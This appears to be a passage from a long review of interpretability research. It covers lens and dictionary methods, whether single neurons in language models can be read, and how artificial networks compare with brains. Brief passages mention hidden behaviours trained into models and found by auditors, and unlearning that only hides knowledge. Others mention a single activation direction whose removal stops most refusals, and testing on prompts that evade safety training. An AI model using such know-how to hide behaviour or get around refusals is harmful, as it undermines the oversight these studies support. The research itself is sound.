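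However, the lens misses much of the model's computation. With the readable part suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Even a correct reading gives the content of a step, such as "nine", but not the mechanism that produced it.

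The J-lens may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the older logit lens, which skips the Jacobian and applies the model's last step directly to earlier layers. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Anthropic's main results concern far larger and newer models, so both findings can be right, but the failed replication is a reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every language model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the method by sorting activations into groups, computing a separate Jacobian for each and largely discarding the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

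### The fractions side by side

The figures for these methods measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. The same GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% or 10%, depending on the measure. The Jacobian lens experiments show that a part's share of variance can greatly understate or overstate how much it matters. Some figures cover one layer and others nearly a whole model, and the figure for attribution graphs depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as insight.

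| Method | Model | Fraction | What it is a fraction of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4, one layer | 10% | Training compute for a model with the same loss |
| Sparse autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | At least 65% | Variance of the activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku, all neuron layers | About 78% | Neuron layers' output, after subtracting the average reconstruction error |
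| Cross-layer transcoder | 18-layer research model, all neuron layers | 50% | Selected test prompts with the same most likely next token |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts for which the researchers found the graph satisfying |
| Parameter decomposition | Four-layer model with 67 million parameters, nearly all layers | 8–27% | Training compute for a model with the same loss |
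| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one layer at a time | At most 10% | Variance of the activations |

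## Whether single neurons in large models can be read directly

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are second networks that researchers have to train, label and check against the original. Researchers did this extra work because the original model's neurons seemed too tangled to read. If the neurons can be read directly after all, researchers can skip the second network and the errors it introduces. They would also have a fixed list of parts, since a model has a definite number of neurons, whereas the features a second network finds change with its size.

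In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the older view was a mistake. Cammarata had helped to establish that view while studying InceptionV1 with Olah, and presents the new one as a working hypothesis. The essay's main claim is that people can now understand most neurons, but a neuron's label can be inaccurate, and even a full set of accurate labels may not explain what the model does.

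### The original evidence for tangled neurons

One of the best-known polysemantic neurons, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the essay. If so, the neuron always detected a single feature, and researchers had described it badly. The new description can be tested, because V shapes on other objects should also activate the neuron.

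Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, which came from work with Olah in 2019. The car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer, apparently to save space. For that to work, later neurons would have to detect this combination and recover the car feature, and Cammarata now says none do. Cammarata knows of no published circuit that spreads a feature over other neurons and then recovers it.

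Losing this example weakens the case for superposition but doesn't disprove superposition. Features did overlap in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues could force the same overlap in an ordinary layer. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two neurons represent a car as (1, 1) and a dog as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap, but the first neuron responds to both. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to show that single neurons can be read directly.

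More direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. Engineers have since changed how they build networks to help deep layers learn. In a version retrained with these changes but the same model size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

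Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that when a network has too few neurons, single neurons will respond to unrelated things. Because the two explanations predict different results, this comparison is stronger evidence than the reinterpretation of any one neuron.

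The 99 to 100% figure applies only to the retrained network. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers, although Cammarata found that even its least legible neurons had spread to neighbouring features rather than becoming arbitrary mixtures. "Easy to interpret" is also a lower standard than the one Cammarata and colleagues applied in 2021 to the curve detectors, which they rebuilt by hand.

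### Labelling neurons in language models

Neurons in many recent language models can have negative activations as well as positive ones, because each neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = s(g) × u

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the same inputs. The function s leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g works as a gate. If g = 3, then s(g) is about 2.9, and the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3, the activation is close to zero for both values of u.

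A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running vector for that token, so the two poles push the model in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) showed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the poles also respond to different input patterns, which are approximately at right angles, and they count each neuron as two features. Someone who ignores the sign could easily mistake a neuron with two clear meanings for one with no clear meaning.

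In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, though these often respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Studies from 2023 had much less success interpreting single neurons. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The change since then reflects newer models, better tools and different criteria, but the figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

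The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron looks polysemantic, but its history connects the meanings. A determined researcher can find some connection between almost any two things, so this kind of explanation is convincing only if it predicts something new about the neuron.

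Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages are loose. They depend on how far down the range of activations the researcher looks. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The percentages also depend on whether the researcher counts closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Tools can also introduce errors. One wrongly assigned the Titanic neuron unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

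In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still describe polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as widespread in large language models. They use several AI agents to explain neurons because single-pass methods struggle to do so.

### Checking whether the labels are accurate

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire group that includes Cammarata, published a companion paper with more demanding tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote a short description of each one. The researchers then checked what a second model could predict from the description alone.

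The second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier. A passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from a random one but much harder to distinguish from a passage about Utah.

A harder test is to simulate a neuron from its description. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced the missing activations with ones predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have undone. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* had called for a test of this kind. However, the result covers only strong activations in one neuron at a time. If every neuron ran on predicted activations, the errors could build up from layer to layer, as they did when researchers ran Anthropic's transcoders without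 correction.

Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture what excites a neuron most, and it would be hard to explain if they had only been fitted to the examples afterwards.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the earlier parts of the model that drove them and the later parts that used them. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. A few were polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role for "tornado".

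These results are best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how distinctive the passages that activate neurons are, compared with those that activate transcoder features. The two scored about the same on the strongest activations, but neurons did noticeably worse when the sample covered the full range. Weak activations matter less individually, but there are many of them, so a complete account would have to include their combined effect.

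A label can also describe when a neuron fires but miss what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to a model. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The passages have nothing else in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs but not from its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

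The choice of test passages can also change the result. When a model processes a "for" loop in computer code, its neurons' activations also depend on the variable names, the length of the program and the code around the loop. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, therefore generated prompts in which these details vary as they do in real code, and subtracted each neuron's response to the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment. Wilam then generated a second set of prompts in the same way to measure how much the readings change by chance. Changing the mixture of surrounding details moved the readings by a median of 2.34 times that amount, so whether a neuron appears to detect "for" loops depends partly on the programs used to test it.

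This is a problem for safety research, which is most concerned with unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on all of these.

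### Neurons inside transcoders

Researchers who train transcoders may often be rediscovering neurons. Each transcoder feature has an input pattern that determines when it activates and an output pattern that it adds to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a feature a "neuron feature" if both patterns matched those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. They looked for such features in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

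In late layers, neuron features accounted for over half of all feature activations. In the Gemma models, this share rose from 57.9% at 1 billion parameters to 82.8% at 27 billion. Neuron features made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, but they fired over ten times as often as other features.

The neuron features were also more stable than the others. When the researchers trained transcoders with 32,000 features from different random seeds, about 94% of the neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the rest. A feature that appears only in some runs may reflect the transcoder more than the model. Their stability therefore supports Cammarata's view that the network's own neurons are the natural parts to study, at least in later layers.

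Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, but only after the researchers trained a linear correction for the neurons' output, which is itself a small second model. Transcoders remained better at reproducing the layer's exact output.

Transcoders also found concepts that no single neuron represents. The researchers chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. The figure for neurons was close to zero, though it reached 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons. Neuron features were also rare in early layers. Transcoders therefore still seem useful for specific phrases and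 for the first steps of a computation.

Earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce suggested that researchers could trace whole circuits through neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used this to build a method that traces a model's answer back through its neurons without a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results were more mixed, with their neuron graphs scoring below graphs from one family of transcoders at practical sizes, but not below those from another. The neuron graphs were still informative, and in one case picked out neurons related to distress in Gemma 3 27B.

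### From labelled neurons to behaviour

If only a few neurons mattered at a time, accurate labels might explain much of a model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues tested whether only a few matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active neurons and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

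A 2.9% rise is small but may not be negligible. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of less than 5% was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute. The conversion differs between models, so this comparison only suggests that the 3,776 discarded neurons were useful.

The test also left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons with the shared expert included, compared with 7.8% without it. When all the neurons were ranked together instead of layer by layer, 12% were enough to stay within the same 2.9%.

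They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to stay within that limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. It rose in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

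| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days, and that would cover only a single token. Most of these neurons presumably have little to do with any particular question about the model, and circuit tracing can set them aside, but a complete account must also cover what they do. By this measure, larger models are harder to explain even though they are sparser.

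The inneratom-ai researchers also suspect that the router makes experts' neurons look more selective than they are, because each neuron receives only tokens the router has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The researchers had not yet tried this on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

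For example, labeling a single neuron does not explain how a model recalls a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can follow how the model recalls it, but no single neuron contains the fact.

Partial readings can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Another experiment tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most appeared only to hide the knowledge, and the neurons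 helped to show how.

Several researchers played down Cammarata's essay when it appeared, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Hilton, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

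The companion paper, which came out three weeks later, partly answers Potts, because its descriptions led to predictions that could have failed. It does much less to answer Hilton. The 90% is the share of neuron poles with a recognisable main job, while Hilton's figure is about how the model works, which also depends on how the neurons combine. Cammarata agrees that some readers took the essay too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

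Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, described the neuron layers as fairly sparse and tractable already in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. But he expected researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and a different tool for the running list of numbers that the layers share.

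## What can be measured and changed in an artificial network and in a brain

Every method described so far relies on being able to read and alter anything inside a network. Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed six advantages of studying artificial networks and urged researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Most of his examples came from image networks, and some of the advantages are weaker for language models.

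### Recording every neuron

The first advantage Olah lists is that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network as often as they like. The recordings contain no noise, and the neurons do not fatigue.

Nobody has come close to this with a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found no recording that captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Their figures show how quickly coverage falls in larger brains:

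| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest simultaneous recording | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | 1 to 4 readings per second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million neurons | 2 readings per second |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 neurons | Fast enough to detect single spikes |

Biological neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The animal recordings in the table use calcium imaging, in which a microscope films a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The glow changes too slowly to show most individual spikes. Neurons in a rodent's cortex fire about four times a second on average, so a reading every half second covers about two spikes and can't show when either occurred. Electrodes can time each spike, but they record a few thousand neurons at most. The human recordings used electrodes that surgeons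 inserted during brain operations, and typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

Brain tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells in mice to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues don't foresee any technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at useful speeds.

Newer microscopes mostly trade one limitation for another. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* reports recording 14,005 neurons simultaneously through the full depth of a mouse's visual cortex. In *CortexCAM*, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) imaged more than 9,000 neurons in freely moving mice. Some larger totals combine several sessions. For example, the 75,909 neurons in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* came from 14 scans of one mouse.

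This advantage applies fully to language models. Researchers don't need to store a model's activations, because running the same text again gives practically the same ones. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has about 1.3 million neurons, storing all the neurons' activations on 10 billion tokens would take about 26 petabytes at two bytes per activation. The main restriction is commercial. Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, so outsiders can't see the activations.

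### Connection strengths

The second advantage Olah lists is that researchers know how strongly each pair of artificial neurons is connected. A connectome shows which biological neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether a connection excites or inhibits. Nearly all detailed connectomes come from electron microscopy, which captures little about the chemical transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine both. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring a circuit's function from its structure is an unsolved problem.

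Neuroscientists can measure a connection directly by attaching electrodes to two cells, stimulating one and recording the other. This gives excellent data but is far too laborious for a large circuit. Passively recording many neurons doesn't determine the connection strengths, because many different sets of strengths can produce the same activity. If neurons A and B always fire together just before neuron C, a recording can't show which of them drives C.

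Unlike artificial networks, brains also have a changing chemical state that researchers can measure only in part. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that one biological circuit can perform different functions depending on neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond. Researchers have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signalling molecules, but they have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

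The weights of a language model are as exact as those of an image network, but they are harder to interpret. In InceptionV1, a researcher can read the link between the window and car detectors from one small grid of weights. Neurons in a language model affect one another through a running list of numbers that the layers share, so a researcher has to calculate each direct link by multiplying the first neuron's output vector by the second's input weights. A model with 1.3 million neurons has more than 800 billion pairs. The weights alone also don't show which tokens will influence one another, because attention depends on the text.

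### Repeated weights

Olah's third advantage is that image networks reuse their weights across an image. If a network applies a curve detector at every point on a 100 by 100 grid, it contains 10,000 copies of the detector, but researchers only have to understand one. Olah estimated that, even on a generous definition of "early", the early vision layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. People could therefore study all 1,000.

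The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it counts each kind of artificial neuron once but every biological neuron separately. V1 also has many similar cells that cover different parts of the visual field. If each kind of cell appeared 10,000 times, V1 would have 15,000 kinds. But biological neurons of the same kind are never exact copies, so a neuroscientist can't assume that what is true of one holds for the rest.

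Language models also reuse their weights, applying the same neurons to every token, so an explanation of a neuron at one position in a text applies at every other position. The largest Gemma 3 model still has 1.3 million distinct neurons, over a thousand times as many as early InceptionV1. Nobody could study them all by hand, which is partly why Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons.

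### Inputs that excite a chosen neuron

A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, the texture of fur, or something that often appears alongside dogs. Olah's fourth advantage is that feature visualisation helps to separate these possibilities, because it adds something to an image only if that makes the neuron respond more. If the resulting image shows only an eye, for example, the neuron is probably detecting eyes rather than whole heads.

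Neuroscientists can train an artificial network to predict a living neuron's responses, then adjust an image to excite the network, because they can't calculate the adjustments from the neuron itself. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such network, which researchers trained on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex and tested on new stimuli. Olah worries that parts of the final image may excite only the artificial network. Researchers can show the image to the animal to test whether it excites the neuron, but this doesn't test whether every part of the image is necessary.

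Feature visualisation is also less reliable in artificial networks than it seems. It needs extra rules to keep the images recognisable, and these rules can affect what the images show. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the method can produce compelling images that have little to do with the computation they are supposed to explain.

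This is the advantage most clearly missing in language models, because a computer can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog" the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers therefore mostly search real text for passages that activate a neuron, or have another model write new ones. Either way, they may miss what the neuron responds to most strongly.

### Changing single neurons

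Researchers can set any neuron in an artificial network to any value and change individual weights. Olah reports that researchers have removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off neurons, and have made a game-playing agent unable to detect one kind of enemy without affecting its other skills.

The closest equivalent in neuroscience is optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons light-sensitive proteins and then use light to activate or silence them. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, researchers aimed light at selected neurons in awake mice while recording thousands of neurons. About 70% of the targeted cells responded. The light can also activate neighbouring cells. Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*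 by measuring how sensitive each neuron was to light aimed nearby and then choosing better places to aim.

Even so, the number of experiments needed is a severe limit. Ruling out every pair of attention heads in one language model took up to 300,000 interventions. At one per second, 300,000 stimulations of an animal's brain would take about three and a half days without a break. A zebrafish's larval stage is too short for researchers to test all 100,000 of its neurons one at a time. Neuroscientists can't use optogenetics for this in living people, and the available methods, such as magnetic stimulation, affect large groups of neurons together.

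Language models also have this advantage, and researchers use it often. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, they tested a causal claim about one step of a process that resembles thought. Neuroscientists could not do an equally precise experiment on a person.

### Studying the same copy

Two laboratories can study exactly the same artificial network. Olah and colleagues all knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah could recognise some neurons from pictures another researcher posted. When one of them worked out what a neuron did, the others could use that as a starting point for explaining the neurons connected to it. Neuroscientists can rarely keep studying a particular biological neuron for long, because probes come out, animals die and neurons change.

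Language models with public weights offer the same benefit, but developers replace their leading models within months. Anthropic's large studies focused on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. Researchers can preserve an old model and keep studying it, but safety researchers usually need to understand the model people use now.

Neuroscience has an advantage over decades because what researchers learned about mice in the 1960s still applies to mice today, even though no two mice have the same brain. A map of one language model applies to its successor only to the extent that the two share features and circuits, and the evidence on how much they share is mixed.

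### What makes artificial networks harder to study

Their size makes language models much harder to explain than the image networks Olah had in mind. It is also a disadvantage compared with small circuits in animals, but not compared with the human brain, which is larger than even a model with trillions of parameters. The brain has an estimated 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and each biological neuron is more complicated than a weighted sum.

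Brains may have a more convenient layout for researchers than artificial networks do. He, Achterberg and colleagues describe theories that evolution favours separate modules because they save energy and can adapt without disrupting one another. Brain damage can affect language while sparing arithmetic and navigation, which suggests that these abilities depend on partly different tissue. Standard language model training has no penalty for connecting distant neurons and no energy limit on how widely a computation spreads. Brains may also learn by more local rules, which could make functions easier to locate.

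However, the brain is less tidy than this suggests. Neuroscientists can read information about what a mouse sees and does from neurons all over its brain, and some regions serve many functions. Engineers can also encourage order in artificial networks in ways that ordinary training doesn't. Researchers have given artificial neurons positions in three-dimensional space to encourage networks to organise their computations as brains do, and OpenAI achieved something similar by limiting the connections in its sparse networks. These networks may be easier to study, but training them doesn't make existing language models more orderly.

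Another difficulty is that artificial networks may use unfamiliar concepts. He, Achterberg and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The developers wanted the networks to recognise objects, but the networks learned something different that worked well on the training images.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that some simple visual features in artificial networks match ones that neuroscientists had found in brains. Researchers also found artificial neurons that respond to a subject both in pictures and in writing, much as a human neuron reported in 2005 responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. These matches are evidence of common ground, but researchers are also most likely to notice features that are already familiar.

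### Progress on brains as grounds for optimism

The researcher Quintin Pope has argued that neuroscience gives a reason to be optimistic about artificial networks. Pope asked readers to imagine researchers studying alien AI systems with 1960s technology. The researchers can't pause or copy the systems, every system is different, and they can insert at most ten electrodes, each much larger than the circuits inside. Judging by progress on artificial networks, one would expect the researchers to learn almost nothing.

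Neuroscientists faced roughly these conditions and still made important discoveries. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats treat electrical stimulation of certain brain regions as a reward. Another researcher reported similar results in people ten years later, and the effect has appeared in every vertebrate tested. Evolution did not select brains for being understandable, so Pope concluded that capable and fairly understandable designs must be easy to find. Engineers who aim for such designs should be able to do better than evolution.

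A commenter objected that brains, unlike artificial networks, have to survive blows to the head and resist parasites. This requires redundancy, which could explain why a crude electrode works at all. Training an artificial network might instead produce something like the shortest program for a task, which would be extremely hard to read or modify.

Pope replied that engineers often train networks with random disturbances, such as switching off some of the neurons at each step, so these networks also have to be robust. Resistance to parasites should make a brain harder to control. Pope also argued that training keeps changing every part of a network, so each part's representations have to remain usable by the others.

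Pope's reply answers much of the objection, but the discovery about rats supports a weaker conclusion than Pope's. It gave neuroscientists a way to influence behaviour without explaining how the brain computes the value of a reward. Another commenter similarly distinguished useful clues about what a system is doing from a full understanding of it. Researchers have since found comparable controls in language models, where removing a single direction from the activations stops most refusals. If such controls are common in both kinds of system, there is good reason to expect useful partial explanations, but much less reason to expect complete ones, which neuroscientists don't have for any mammalian brain.

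### Mistakes that neuroscientists have already made

Neuroscientists have learned over decades how experiments on neural systems can mislead. A common mistake is to assume that a system uses any information a researcher can find in it. In people, decoders (the neuroscientist's equivalent of probes) can identify a visible object's category from signals in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they learned.

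To show that the system uses the information, a researcher has to change the information and check whether later activity and behaviour change as expected. Even then, a decoder shows only that information is present, not how the system worked it out. He, Achterberg and colleagues quote a neuroscience paper's summary of the problem: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

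Interventions can mislead too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, but birds with permanent damage to it soon recovered. The silencing also disturbed other regions that normally receive signals from it. A researcher who saw only the effect of silencing might conclude that the region was essential for singing, while one who saw only the recovered birds might conclude that it did nothing.

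Artificial networks can compensate as well. When researchers remove a single attention head, later parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss, which can make an important head look useless. The amount of compensation varies with the input. The network isn't trained during the experiment, so the compensation must come from mechanisms it already has, such as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

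Disabling parts both separately and together can reveal such backups. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement, and neurons on both sides of the brain kept up activity that predicted it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. It took both results to show that each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. This is a reason to remove attention heads in combinations as well as one by one.

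Neuroscientists also learned not to take the unit of explanation for granted. Early researchers hoped to explain perception through single selective cells, but later work found that groups of neurons can carry information that their most selective members don't account for. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode what an animal was doing after they excluded the neurons that were individually selective for it. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test. This applies directly to the dispute over Cammarata's essay, because clear labels for most neurons would not establish that neurons are the right units for explaining every behaviour.

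### Levels of description

Two explanations of a system can also appear to compete when they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. In an example from He, Achterberg and colleagues, a cash register adds prices, may do so with decimal digits and carrying, and may use either mechanical wheels or silicon circuits.

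The networks that learned clock arithmetic fit this scheme well. At the computational level, they add numbers that wrap around. At the algorithmic level, one uses the Clock method and another the Pizza method. The implementation consists of the particular weights and neurons that represent the waves. A correct explanation of one level can leave the others unexplained.

He, Achterberg and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. Suppose researchers want to know how a model deceives people. Before looking for a deception circuit, they need to decide what counts as deception and measure when the model does it. Otherwise they might find a circuit for saying false things, which would also be active when the model writes fiction or makes an honest mistake.

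The levels don't always have clear boundaries. An image classifier's task could be described as recognising objects, with texture as part of its method, or as recognising textures, and both descriptions fit the same network. Some neuroscientists have proposed changing or adding levels, or questioned whether the scheme is useful at all.

Higher levels of description may be more stable. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm in some language-model circuits remains similar across training and model sizes even as the components that carry it out change. If this is common, researchers could reuse some of their explanations for new models, but they would still need to map each new model's components to explain it completely.

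### What better access can speed up

The advantages that carry over to language models mostly help with collecting data and testing causes, both of which are far easier than in neuroscience. In one afternoon, researchers can record a million artificial neurons on any text they choose, form a guess about one, and test it by changing that neuron alone. In a mouse, the recording would be slower and noisier, the intervention less precise, and much of the brain out of reach.

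Access helps much less with working out which concepts to look for. In neuroscience, data have sometimes arrived faster than ideas for explaining them. Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory developed a microscope that could record a million mouse neurons and found continuous activity that was clearly distinct from noise. Asked what it was for, Vaziri said "We still don't know", according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*. More generally, He, Achterberg and colleagues conclude that better tools for recording neurons and mapping their connections have not automatically led to a better understanding of the brain.

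ARC's researchers have full access to their 432-parameter network but still can't explain most of its 16 neurons. They could easily make more recordings, but that wouldn't obviously help. They need an idea about what those neurons compute together.

Access can still help indirectly, because researchers who can test ideas quickly lose little by trying bad ones. A neuroscientist might spend months preparing an experiment that refutes a hypothesis, while an interpretability researcher can often refute one in minutes. AI agents can now also propose and test descriptions of neurons without waiting for a person. But they write in ordinary language, so if a network relies on a concept nobody has named, they may describe that concept only as a long list of examples.

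## Systems whose complete wiring is known

Researchers have complete or nearly complete wiring maps of a microprocessor, a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain, and a complete list of the genes in a very simple bacterium. These systems are a good test of whether complete data lead to understanding. A map of a brain's wiring usually omits the strengths of the connections and the chemicals that change them, while an artificial network comes with its exact weights. When researchers still don't understand a system because they lack such data, that is weak evidence about artificial networks. It is a worse sign if they lack the right concepts, because interpretability researchers could have the same problem.

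### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor that ran early home computers such as the Apple I. A group called Visual6502 removed the casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections between the 3,510 transistors that act as electrically controlled switches. The group also wrote a simulator accurate enough to run old video games.

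In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this reconstruction to test neuroscience methods on a system people already understand. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and recorded every transistor while it started each game.

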